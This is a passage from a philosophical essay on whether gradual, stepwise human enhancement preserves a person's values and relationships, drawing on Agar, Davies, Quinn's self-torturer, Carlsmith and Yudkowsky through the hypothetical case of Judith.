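This is true, but it doesn't show much. If a treatment brought a patient back from advanced dementia over ten years, nobody would tell her to refuse it because gradual changes can be bad. We judge both the decline and the recovery by how they end, not by how slowly they happen. Agar's reply succeeds against the view that any outcome is fine if a person reaches it slowly, but it gives us no reason to think that Judith's outcome resembles dementia.

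Agar himself thinks becoming posthuman differs from dementia in an important way. He says in the same letter that there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, and he thinks the same of being a chimpanzee. His values make it a mistake for him to become a chimpanzee, and he believes they also make it a mistake for him to become posthuman. But dementia is bad by almost anybody's standards, including those of most people in its early stages. To support his view, Agar needs an example of a slow change that damages nobody's abilities and leaves the person content, but that she would still have been right to resist.

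His reply also overlooks another reading of the objection. Danaher may mean that going slowly would lead to a different outcome, rather than make the same one acceptable. If Judith has a hundred years in which to keep visiting her sister and tending the garden, she might still care about them at the end. Dementia can't test this, because it destroys the abilities she would need to keep caring. In an earlier book, *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar wrote with some approval of a more gradual approach to the goals of radical enhancement, one that would leave us able to relate to our former selves and our children.

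Danaher's other main objection was that Agar compares enhancement with a comfortable adult life, when the real alternative may be death. Agar accepts that this could change the answer, just as it makes sense to jump from an out-of-control car heading for a cliff even though the jump might kill you. But he would still prefer to survive as a moderately enhanced human. He adds that his argument here gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension, so it applies to what the clinic does to Judith's mind and not to its stopping her ageing.

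### Keeping what we already value

Ben Davies (2016), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, gives the kind of example Agar needs. He imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. Over the years the work draws them apart, until they stay together mainly to look good to voters. The change is gradual, neither of them loses any abilities, and looking back they regard their early love as naïve. Davies thinks that if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist it.

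Davies explains why by drawing on the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argues that we have some reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something better. For example, Cohen's view implies that it would be wrong to smash a beautiful statue to make a slightly finer one from the pieces. Cohen calls this a conservative bias, and he allows that a large enough gain can outweigh it. Davies thinks the bias is most convincing when applied to people. Someone who dropped a friend on meeting a wittier one would have misunderstood friendship. Somebody else might provide companionship more efficiently, but you want it with this friend, partly because of the history you share.

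This strengthens Agar's worry, because it no longer depends on which values are human. In the announcement of a talk for Aarhus University's *Human Futures seminar*, Agar wrote that useful advice about enhancement should reflect what humans typically value. One of his illustrations is *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, the 1956 film in which aliens turn people into contented, emotionless replacements. He thinks it isn't objectively bad to be one of the replacements, but it would be a mistake for a human to become one. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Roman pagans, American segregationists and anti-communists also saw the changes they opposed as alien takeovers, and wonders whether Agar is in a similar position.

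Davies avoids this difficulty by asking what a particular person cares about. A young radical may dread turning into a ruthless capitalist like her father, and she has a reason to resist even though capitalism is perfectly human. Somebody who longed to be free of all emotion might not lose much by becoming one of the film's replacements. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, has similar doubts about universal human values. Beyond a certain minimum, he thinks, people value different things, and some of them chafe at human limits. We can also value being open to changes in our values.

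Another challenge is that our present values may not be neutral. *Adapting Ourselves, Instead of the Environment* argues that technology has already shaped the values we use to decide what to preserve. This is probably true, but it's a weak objection to Davies, because Judith still has reason not to lose her love for her sister even if that love owes a good deal to the telephone.

#### What would happen to her relationships?

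The conservative bias counts against enhancement only if enhancement would destroy something. Agar thinks it would damage relationships whether one partner is enhanced or both are. If only one is enhanced, she will find their shared pleasures too simple, and the marriage will come to resemble the relationship between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, their interests will probably grow apart.

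Davies sees little evidence for the second prediction. Someone who gives up Bach for music too complex for us to imagine will still be interested in music, so a couple who met through music may still have it in common. He also thinks an unequal couple could manage if the enhanced partner had enough time to use her new abilities elsewhere. They could still enjoy food, sex, sport, conversation and travel together. He points out that many marriages remain valuable after one partner develops dementia, but he warns against relying on this comparison, because the patient needs care and is less aware of the gap, and because a radical enhancement might open a much wider gap than any we know.

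Davies concludes that people who value their relationships have a reason to hesitate, but that the benefits could outweigh it. That seems about right, although it leaves out the other people in those relationships, who don't get to make the choice. If Judith enhances herself, her sister may lose her without getting anything in return.

#### Sudden or radical?

An anonymous reviewer of Davies's paper suggested that Agar's examples trouble us because the changes are sudden. On this view, we regret it less when two lovers drift apart over several years, even if one partner's enhancement is the cause, than when it happens overnight. Davies partly agrees, and suggests that slow change might be better because partners who change gradually can influence each other's development. If Judith's enhancement took a century instead of a night, her sister would have time to object, ask to join her, or take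 up topology.

He still insists that we should sometimes resist a radical change made up of moderate steps, even if we wouldn't regret any single step. The political couple are an example. He thinks it would be tragic for them to look back on their love as completely meaningless, which could happen whether they changed slowly or quickly.

Gradual change therefore helps to the extent that people use the time to maintain their attachments. The couple, for example, had years to notice what was happening but spent that time campaigning.

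Agar's remaining worry is that nobody who enhanced herself would ever have a reason to stop. Davies compares this to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better with every step. Some people might never sit down, and so never enjoy any of it. Most would eventually decide that a spot was good enough, even though the next one was a little better. Agar could ask why Judith shouldn't just stay as she is. Davies answers that some people might prefer that, but nothing requires it. He thinks a person needs some long period with stable values, but it doesn't have to be at the level of an ordinary adult.

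#### Does a much longer life have the same effect?

The century route requires a very long life, so it matters whether living longer would itself turn Judith against what she loves. In *Humanity's End*, Agar argued that people who had stopped ageing would have so much more to lose by dying that even a trip to the cinema would seem too risky. He expected them to stay at home and their relationships to suffer.

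Davies doubts that people calculate risks in this way. He also distinguishes between no longer wanting something and being put off by its circumstances. Petra wants to hunt Sumatran tigers. If she learns that it is illegal, she may decide not to but still want to. If she becomes convinced that it is cruel, she no longer wants to. If Judith were afraid of traffic, she would be like Petra learning that the hunt is illegal. She would still love her sister, and the longer they went without seeing each other, the more a visit would be worth the risk. Enhancing her mind might make her more like Petra becoming convinced that hunting is cruel, because she could stop seeing the point of the visits. The conservative bias is therefore a reason for caution about the mental part of Judith's treatment but not about the part that keeps her alive.

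### One generation at a time

Perhaps nobody has to lose interest in her earlier life if no single person goes all the way from unenhanced to radically enhanced. The Transhumanist FAQ, which Weir quotes, says that posthumans might result from many small changes that add up to a profound one. Blackford thinks moderate enhancement has to come before radical enhancement, with opportunities to reconsider along the way. He compares the process to building a medieval cathedral, which no single generation could finish.

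A more detailed proposal of this kind is called weak transhumanism. (According to the abstract of *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, the label also describes the position of the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, which Danaher has criticised in favour of a more classic transhumanism.) The proposal starts from Agar's approval of moderate enhancement. A society enhances itself moderately and lives with the results until they become normal. Its members then decide whether to do it again, and after enough generations people are radically enhanced by our standards, though not by those of their parents.

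There is an immediate difficulty. Children born in the eleventh generation don't automatically start with everything their ancestors acquired. If they had to receive all of it as adults, they would face exactly the leap that the plan was supposed to avoid. Weak transhumanism therefore has three conditions:

- any new enhancement must have only moderate effects compared with the person's own baseline;
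- the baseline is her condition at the age of two or later;
- some enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood, so that she never experiences their effects as a radical change.

The age is so early because a very young child has only a rudimentary identity and no views about marathons or science. On average, people remember nothing from before their third birthday, so an infant has little earlier life to become estranged from.

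An example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose each generation adds 25 per cent to adult capacity, and passes on everything so far to its children before they turn two. (The baseline then has to mean the adult capacity a child can already expect at that age, since ordinary growing up would otherwise count as radical.)

| Generation | Capacity from early childhood enhancements | Capacity after the adult treatment | Change the adult experiences |
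|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 25% |
| 5 | 2.44 | 3.05 | 25% |
| 11 | 9.31 | 11.64 | 25% |

The eleventh generation is more than eleven times as capable as we are, yet no one in it has gone through more than a moderate change. If generations are thirty years apart, this takes about three centuries.

The same rules would forbid the century route. Each of Judith's visits changes her only slightly from the one before, but the first condition measures change from a fixed baseline. If 25 per cent is the limit, she would have to stop after nine visits, because the tenth would take her to 26 per cent. This makes the proposal much stricter than the advice to take small steps. It also avoids the sorites problem in her case, since a long series of tiny changes counts as one large change.

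The drawback is that no adult alive at the beginning will become posthuman. Defenders of the proposal admit that this will disappoint most transhumanists, who hoped to become posthuman themselves, and that there is no guarantee anybody ever will. It also limits what we can learn about Judith from the proposal. Agar feared that an enhanced person would stop caring about her earlier life. Weak transhumanism avoids that problem because nobody would have a radically different earlier life to care about, but it doesn't show that an adult could grow that far, however slowly, and still love what she used to love.

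#### When to stop, and who may catch up

Moderate steps may not always be available. A society might enhance itself several times and then discover that the only further improvement is radical. Under weak transhumanism, it would then have to stop.

The exception is for people who have fallen behind. Some communities may refuse every enhancement, much as the Amish avoid much of modern technology, and a member might change her mind after the rest of society has enhanced itself. She could then have a radical enhancement to reach the new normal level. Doctors would first assess her physical and mental health and make sure she understood the risks. Some countries require similar checks before voluntary euthanasia, and the comparison fits because she would in effect be consenting to the psychological death of her earlier self.

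This exception is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If informed consent is enough for the latecomer but not for Judith at forty, the reason must be that the latecomer would gain things that Judith wouldn't. She could join in the science and sport of the people around her, and would no longer risk having a lower moral status than theirs. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Agar fears that radically enhanced beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for important goals, as we sacrifice animals in medical research. These are reasons to keep up with one's neighbours, but the latecomer's attachment to her earlier life is in just as much danger as Judith's would be.

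#### Tipping points and lost ancestors

Repeated moderate steps might also set off a radical change that nobody intended, such as a runaway increase in intelligence. Defenders of weak transhumanism think physical and biological limits would probably prevent this in human beings unless they had uploaded their minds, which would already be a radical step. They accept that there may be other tipping points, like those at which a warming climate could change irreversibly, but think enhancement would be easier to halt. Our economies produce greenhouse gases continuously, whereas a society that enhanced itself once in a generation would have decades to study the results and wouldn't come to depend on the next round. This is less reassuring about effects that take several generations to appear.

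Finally, there may be a loss that no particular person suffers. Each generation understands its parents, but the eleventh may be unable to relate to us, appreciate our discoveries or learn anything from our lives. Descendants might be curious about ancestors who lived so recently, but their interest would be mostly anthropological. If *Homo erectus* had died out a few centuries ago rather than roughly 108,000 years ago, we might be more interested in them, but we would still turn to our own species for philosophy and art. Defenders of the proposal therefore concede the loss, but regard it as a downside of progress that each generation would have accepted knowingly and could have stopped.

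Cohen's conservative bias still applies when nobody is left to object to the loss. If Austen's novels are valuable, there is something to regret in a future where no one can enjoy them, even if it has better books. Agar likewise sees nothing wrong with preferring human children, since some parents would find it an obstacle to love if their children considered them contemptibly primitive. He mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents can't relate to children whose minds are far beyond theirs. Weak transhumanism largely answers this worry for one generation because it keeps the gap between parent and child small, but the gap between the original parents and their descendants grows with each later generation.

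The loss might not stay in the past, either. Judith has stopped ageing, so if she belongs to the first generation and takes only its moderate enhancement, she could still be alive when the eleventh generation has grown up. She would be about 340, and her descendants would be roughly nine times as capable as she was. She would then qualify for the exception and could ask the clinic for a leap almost as large as the one she turned down at forty.

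## If each stage approves the next, is the final result approved?

Judith might think she needs no rule to stop her at the ninth visit, because she can stop whenever she likes. Before each treatment, the clinic asks whether she wants to go on. If she agrees a hundred times, it seems odd to say she never approved of what she became.

Spelled out, the argument for stepwise endorsement runs like this:

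1. Judith at forty approves of becoming the woman who leaves the first visit.
2. The woman who leaves each visit approves of becoming the woman who leaves the next.
3. If A approves of becoming B, and B approves of becoming C, then A approves of becoming C.
4. So Judith at forty approves of becoming the woman who leaves the hundredth visit.

The clinic can establish the first two lines by asking her. The gap is in line 3, because each stage can approve of the next without the first approving of the last, and the same is true of psychological connectedness. Suppose each president of a chess club picks a successor she admires. By the tenth president, the club may play nothing but poker. The founder admired the second president, but that doesn't mean she would have approved of the tenth.

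Line 3 can fail even if Judith never changes her mind, because she may prefer each single step without preferring the whole series. It can also fail because each step changes the judge as well as what she is judging. Philosophers and essayists have a well-known example of each.

### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the highest ones are agony. Once a week he can try every setting. He then returns to the one he was on and decides whether to move up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000 and is permanent.

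Moving up a setting looks sensible every time because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. After 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0. The process was very gradual, he approved of every step, and he could compare all the settings before each decision. His values haven't changed either, since he still wants money and hates pain as he did at the start.

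Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) explains that the man may prefer setting 51 to setting 4 because of the money, and 103 to 51 for the same reason, but this doesn't mean he prefers 103 to 4. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food won't make us look fatter, but many bites will. He suggested that pleasant puffs of smoke may be related to lung cancer in the same way, and moments of idleness to wasted lives.

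Judith could fall into this trap. Suppose each visit makes her slightly quicker at mathematics and slightly less patient with slow conversation. Each time, she easily notices the gain but can't detect the loss. After a hundred visits she can't bear an evening with her sister, and she hates this about herself. She still loves her sister as much as she did at forty, and would undo the whole series if she could.

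Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But if he planned to stop at 150, then at 150 he still prefers 151, and on the usual account of rational choice he shouldn't pass up something he prefers, all things considered. According to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), under orthodox theory he prefers the higher of any two neighbouring settings. If he acts on that preference a thousand times, he ends up in agony. The article reports on a talk by Sergio Tenenbaum, who had written a paper with Diana Raffman that approaches the puzzle through vagueness and plans. Vagueness matters because "free of serious pain" is vague in the way "heap" is, and no single click of the dial seems to move him from being free of serious pain to being in it.

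In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore grants that each advance would satisfy the man's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he always ought to advance. This makes sense if the man can judge whole courses of action, not just the next click. He prefers stopping at 150 to ending at 1,000, and always advancing leads to 1,000.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The self-torturer seems to have little reason to revise his, because he knew when he made the plan that he would prefer setting 151 once he reached setting 150. Judith's case is less clear, because by the visit at which she meant to stop, she understands things she couldn't have understood at forty. That could be an excellent reason to change the plan, or it could be exactly what she made the plan to guard against.

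*Self torture and group beneficence* (1997) relates Quinn's argument to moral puzzles about actions that each do tiny or imperceptible harm to many people. The comparison suits Judith because her stages are a little like different people. Each one enjoys the improvement from her own visit and does undetectable harm to all the later ones.

### Gandhi and the pills

In Quinn's case, the man at the end agrees with the man at the beginning that the result is terrible. Scott Alexander's essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes a case in which they disagree. Someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be unlikely to kill anybody and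 could save lives by giving the money to charity.

The offers keep coming. On reflection, the original Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop, because 95 per cent is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to a man with 95 per cent of his reluctance to kill, who thinks 90 per cent would be fine. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points more murderous than himself, but no more, the series still ends with a Gandhi who carries out a massacre in Delhi.

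The self-torturer's preferences stay fixed but contradict one another when combined. Gandhi's preferences keep changing, but they can be consistent at each stage. We can therefore discover the self-torturer's mistake by asking him about it at setting 1,000, while a Gandhi with no reluctance left will say that everything has turned out well. Showing the self-torturer the whole series at setting 50 might also help, because he dreads where it leads. A Gandhi who has taken fifty pills could look at the whole series and still ask for the next one.

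Judith's enhancement could go wrong in either way. If she loses patience with her sister and hates having lost it, she is like the self-torturer and would ask the clinic for help. If she loses patience and concludes that her sister was never very interesting, she is like Gandhi and wouldn't ask.

Slippery slopes can also occur without contradictory preferences or changing values. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) describes slopes on which one step makes the next easier. If Judith's first ten visits involve surgery and the rest only an injection, she may go on to the eleventh simply because it has become easy.

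### One series, three rules

How far Judith can drift depends on who has to approve. Suppose her values can be placed on a single scale, with her values at age forty at 0. Positive numbers mean she cares more about ideas and less about particular people, and at 100 she has no interest in her sister. Negative numbers mean she has become more devoted to the people around her. Suppose also that each stage of Judith accepts any successor within 5 points of herself.

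If only the previous stage has to approve, Judith can move 5 points at every visit. Over twenty visits she can move 100 points, although no stage has approved a change of more than 5.

If the original Judith has to approve every stage, she can never go beyond 5 in either direction. This limit works like the fixed baseline of weak transhumanism, but applies to her values instead of her capacities.

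If every earlier stage has to approve, the limits are tighter still, because each new stage must also approve all the stages after it. Once Judith has moved from 0 to 3, for example, all later stages must lie within 5 points of both, which leaves the range from −2 to 5. Over the whole series, her highest and lowest positions can't be more than 5 points apart.

| Judith's positions | Previous stage approves | Original Judith approves | Every earlier stage approves |
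|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15 and so on to 100 | Allowed | Not allowed beyond 5 | Not allowed beyond 5 |
| 0, 4, 0, −4 | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed to reach −4 |
| 0, 5, −5 | Not allowed to reach −5 | Allowed | Not allowed to reach −5 |
| 0, 3, −1, 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The move from 5 to −5 shows why the original Judith's approval isn't enough. She would accept both positions, but they are 10 points apart, and the Judith who arrives for that visit at 5 would reject the change. The clinic would therefore need the current Judith's consent as well as the original's approval. Requiring approval from every earlier stage would secure both, but a woman who had been changing for decades would then have to satisfy many former selves, some of whom she might consider foolish.

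Asking the original is also impractical because she is no longer there by the second visit. Judith at forty could leave written instructions, but she can't anticipate every question, and the later Judith will be among the people who interpret them.

These results assume that every stage is equally tolerant of change. If each stage accepts a change 10 per cent smaller than the one before, the steps are 5, 4.5, 4.05 and so on, and their total never exceeds 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 points, however many visits Judith makes. If each stage is 10 per cent more tolerant than the one before, she can pass 100 points at the twelfth visit instead of reaching it at the twentieth. Approval by the previous stage can therefore limit drift if people become more cautious fast enough as they change. But a treatment that made Judith more open to new experiences would make her more tolerant of change.

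### Committing to a stopping point

Alexander suggests that Gandhi commit to a limit, for example by swearing an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust himself to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this kind of limit a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, because it is an arbitrary point that takes on special importance as a boundary.

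An arbitrary stopping point can help if it is chosen in advance. Alexander gives the example of a computer game that he means to stop playing at midnight. At midnight, another ten minutes of play looks better than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 it does again. But if he settled on midnight earlier in the evening, he can stop then, because he sees that he is unlikely to respect any other stopping time and that playing on probably means playing until dawn. The self-torturer can reason in the same way. If he doesn't stop at 150 as planned, he has no good reason to expect that he will stop at 151, so going past 150 may lead to agony.

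In theory, Gandhi could manage without an oath if he could predict exactly how every later Gandhi would choose. Suppose the pills run out when his reluctance reaches 0, and each Gandhi takes the next pill unless it would lead him to end up more than 5 points below where he is now. Working backwards:

- A Gandhi at 5 or below will go all the way to 0.
- A Gandhi at 6 will refuse the next pill, because he would end up at 0, which is 6 points away.
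- A Gandhi anywhere from 7 to 11 can therefore count on stopping at 6, and will go that far.
- A Gandhi at 12 will refuse, because he would end up at 6.

The pattern repeats every 6 points. The original Gandhi takes four pills, stops at 96 and keeps $4 million, which is almost as good as the $5 million he wanted. But this works only if he predicts his successors perfectly. If the pills ran out at 1 instead of 0, every stopping point would shift by a point, so a Gandhi who was slightly wrong about the last pill would be wrong about all his successors. Judith can't predict herself that precisely. Quoidbach and colleagues found that people underestimate how much they will change over the next ten years, even in ordinary life.

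With an oath, Judith needs less foresight but more loyalty to her earlier decision. As Alexander notes, the Gandhi at 95 would like to move his predecessor's line to 90. The pills affect only his reluctance to murder, so perhaps he still cares about keeping his word. Judith's visits change far more. After fifty of them, she may regard a promise made at forty much as an adult regards her vow at seven never to marry. She also chose the stopping point when she knew least about what lay beyond it.

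### Choosing which later selves to trust

A defender of stepwise endorsement can give up line 3 of the argument and make a weaker claim. Perhaps Judith at forty approves of the procedure but not of the final result, which she can't imagine. She trusts whatever she would come to want through small steps that she endorsed as she took them, much as someone might leave a decision to a panel of experts without knowing what they will decide.

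In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a closely related view that is popular in ethics. It holds that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value, one with full information and perhaps more intelligence or imagination. Carlsmith finds the view attractive but doubts that it can provide an authoritative standard. There are many ways to idealize a person, and the resulting versions may value different things.

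One reason is that the order of events may matter. Someone who reads the Stoics before she falls in love may end up with different values from someone who reads them afterwards, even if both eventually have all the same experiences. Judith's clinic could make such a difference much larger. Suppose one Judith has her reasoning enhanced first and moves 5 points at a time towards ideas, while another has her emotions enhanced first and moves 5 points at a time towards people. After twenty visits they are at 100 and −100, though they began as the same woman and approved of every step. If each result is what Judith at forty "really" wanted, then she wanted opposite things.

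Ruling out changes that depend on false beliefs doesn't help. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on him. He may consider the book brainwashing now, but if he reads it, he will think it opened his eyes. The later self's approval therefore proves very little. Carlsmith points out that anyone able to brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you see the process as enlightenment.

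Judith could demand more checks. Carlsmith considers a standard under which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten copies have to endorse every step of their reasoning. He sees no reason to choose ten copies over a hundred, or a thousand years over a billion, and somebody would still have to check the second ten.

Carlsmith accepts that the different routes might converge, and thinks that even partial agreement would be useful. For example, hardly any of the people he could plausibly become would want to devote themselves to eating bricks, so he can conclude that doing so would be a mistake for him. But where the routes diverge, a person has to choose which of her possible selves to trust, and how much. One of Carlsmith's friends was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith replies that the friend would be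 free to reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

In a discussion of the essay, Carlsmith agreed that it can be reasonable to defer to a version of oneself reached by small steps, with each version approving the next, even about how to continue. But he becomes less confident as the steps accumulate. He imagines a ghostly copy of himself that can explore all of space and time and eventually builds a civilization of ghosts. He would readily take the copy's advice early on. Once the ghosts became incomprehensible, he thinks, deciding whether they had gone astray would be more like making a choice than discovering something.

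This seems the right way to treat Judith's approval of the procedure. She can sensibly trust the woman who leaves the third visit, because she has a fair idea of what that woman will be like. But if she says at forty that she trusts the final result, whatever it is, she has approved of 100 and −100 equally, and it is hard to see what that approval protects.

### Distance

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), offers a way to describe how far Judith's trust would have to extend. It proposes that an extremely powerful AI serving humanity should act on what people would want, where they would agree, if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B.

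Yudkowsky uses the word "distance" for the difficulty of explaining such a wish to the person as he is now. It also reflects how firm the steps are that lead from one to the other. He describes three ranges:

- at short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained;
- at medium distance, he would need a long education and a good deal of argument, after which the answer would seem obvious;
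- at long distance, he would find the wish blankly incomprehensible.

Fred's wish for box B is at short distance. Each Judith is probably at short distance from the one before, and could easily explain her new interests to her. But a hundred short distances can add up to a long one, so Judith at 140 may be unable to explain herself to Judith at 40.

Yudkowsky gives less weight to a later self's wishes the more distant that self is. He thinks someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for other people's good. He thinks an AI might look further ahead, but should become reluctant to act on a distant self's requests much sooner than it ignores that self's objections. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for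 reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Judith could use the same asymmetry. If she has reason to believe that the woman of 140 would be horrified that she had burned her grandmother's letters, she should keep them, even if she can't imagine why they would matter. She needn't devote her life to a project she doesn't understand just because that woman would admire it. The rule is sensible because keeping the letters is easy and burning them is irreversible. It would be less sensible if heeding such a distant objection required a great sacrifice. Yudkowsky calls distance an ad hoc idea that he expected to replace, and offers no way to calculate it.

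### What an original veto would have prevented

Giving Judith at forty the last word assumes that she is a good judge. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines people from the America of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be glad to see that slavery had ended. But he thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. A veto for the people of 1800 could have prevented some of the best changes of the next two centuries.

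The same problem arises for a single person. Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, describes a man who sets out to become more altruistic and keeps widening what he cares about, from sentient creatures to all living things and eventually to things like rocks. Readers of the post disagreed about where he went wrong. One thought it must have been at the first step, and another thought it was at the last, since only that one was plainly wrong. Yudkowsky joked that an AI would ask its user to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule against it. In another reader's continuation of the joke, the user says he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, but first asks for a general rule for which upgrades are safe.

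Judith is in much the same position, because she may need the enhancement to judge it. Armstrong's readers proposed several ways out. One considered letting a person block any change whose eventual consequences he would dislike under his present values, but noticed that a profound racist would then remain racist forever. As a compromise, this reader suggested limiting the improved self to two or three steps from the present one, which would let Judith move 10 or 15 points. But the reader would also allow the limit to rise later if the improved self agreed, so the chain could start growing again.

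Another reader wanted each new stage to make its case to the original, who would have to approve it before the process continued. Someone else thought the original should have no vote on the final result until after working through all the arguments. He imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to give black people rights because women would be next. The man correctly foresees where the reasoning leads but doesn't yet understand why.

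Both suggestions make approval depend on reasons, which helps distinguish moral growth from Gandhi's pills. An abolitionist could offer a slaveholder arguments and ask him to imagine being a slave. Gandhi takes the pills for the money, and they give him no new reason to think better of murder. If Judith comes to care less about her garden because she has learned something about gardens, she could in principle explain this to the woman of forty, but she would have no such reason to give if the clinic had merely turned down her interest in plants. The test isn't perfect. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that a much cleverer being might persuade us by hypnosis or manipulation, and might even consider that an ethical way to deal with lesser minds.

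Children are the hardest case for anyone who wants to give the original self a veto. In another comment on the post, a reader imagines children who foresee that they will come to care more about work and less about play, conclude that growing up is a problem, and look for a safe way to avoid it. We would probably not let them avoid it. No explanation would persuade every six-year-old to grow up either, because some of what adults value is too remote from what a child values. Yudkowsky suggests that a future society might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding where to go from there.

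These examples show that letting the first stage veto later ones can prevent improvement, but they don't show that a chain without a veto leads to improvement. We call the changes since 1800 moral growth partly because we hold the values they led to, and a Gandhi at the end of his series of pills would approve of them just as warmly. To tell growth from decay, we need some standard other than the approval of whoever comes last. For slavery we have one, because slaves could testify at the time to what was wrong with it, but Judith has no comparable witnesses to what the woman of 140 will be like.

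She also differs from a child, whose values are still forming. Agar denies that a child's wishes have the same authority as an adult's. A defender could answer that Judith's values only seem settled to her, and that she will go on changing as other adults do. That is a good reason for Judith at forty not to insist on staying exactly as she is, but she needn't give up her say altogether, because she can expect to change and still care how she changes.

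Judith also doesn't have to apply one rule to everything. She could let her taste in music change in whatever way she approves at each visit, but give her forty-year-old self a lasting veto over a few things she is least willing to lose. As the racist's example shows, the convictions people hold most firmly may be the ones that most need to change, so it would be safer to protect an attachment than an opinion. She could commit to staying close to her sister, for example, and still be free to change her mind about almost everything else.

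## Does slow growth keep experience worth having?

Even if Judith stays close to her sister and approves of what she becomes, she still has a very long life to fill. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could fill an endless one. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a Karel Čapek play who stopped ageing at 42 when she took an elixir. She is now 342, and everything that could interest a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored and cold, and she dies after refusing another dose.

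Williams thought any endless life faces a dilemma. If a person's character stays the same, she will eventually have had every experience that could matter to someone like her and become bored. If her character changes, she may keep finding new things to do, but the later life may have so little to do with her present aims that she has no reason to look forward to it.

Hauskeller (2021) writes in *When Death Comes Too Late* that most critics have rejected this argument. A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version, in which some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Ordinary old age gives little sign of the problem. Bostrom cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which life satisfaction rose slightly between people's twenties and their eighties. But people in their eighties have lived only about a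 quarter as long as Elina.

Steady growth might keep experience worth having, because a growing mind keeps finding new things to do. Bostrom's remark that a very long life needs continued mental growth supports this idea. If the mind grows slowly, each stage can also share most of its aims with the stage before. But this has the same gap as stepwise endorsement, since a person's aims could still drift a long way over a century.

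In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a reply to the second half. He says he has no single desire that spans eternity, but he wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow. He asks whether it shouldn't be enough if he can achieve every present goal he can concretely envision, and each later self can do the same. This seems a fair answer to Williams. Judith at forty has plans for the next few decades, and a life that fulfils them serves her aims even if it then goes on to something else.

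Judith might also avoid the dilemma by changing some things and not others. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* proposes that we shouldn't get bored with our most basic values, such as caring about other minds, or with routine processes such as breathing, but should look for novelty in between. On this view, Judith could lose interest in chess openings and move on without tiring of her sister. Her character could stay stable in the ways that matter to her while her interests changed, however fast she grew.

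### A rule with two limits

One of the laws in Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) is that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence. The essay condenses Fun Theory, his series of essays on what would make a technologically advanced future worth living in, into advice for novelists and futurists.

Growth can be too slow if experience accumulates faster than a mind can make sense of it. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky worries about a mind overwhelmed by disconnected memories and associations. Someone who has learned thirty languages one by one may struggle to keep them apart, but a better mind might see the few patterns that all thirty are built from. So a person who keeps having adventures may need to become more intelligent to make sense of them.

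How long growth can continue depends on how much of it a person needs. Suppose the value of her experience rises with the cube of her brain's size, and she demands a 2 per cent improvement every year. Her brain must then grow by

1.02^(1/3) − 1 ≈ 0.0066,

or about 0.66 per cent a year, which makes it ten times larger roughly every 350 years. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so Yudkowsky gives such a life about 28,000 years. (That figure uses all eighty factors of ten. A human brain already contains roughly 10^26 atoms, so a person starting with one would have about 19,000 years.) Someone content with a 1 per cent improvement could last about twice as long. Someone content with a fixed amount of growth each year, instead of a fixed percentage, might last until the end of the universe.

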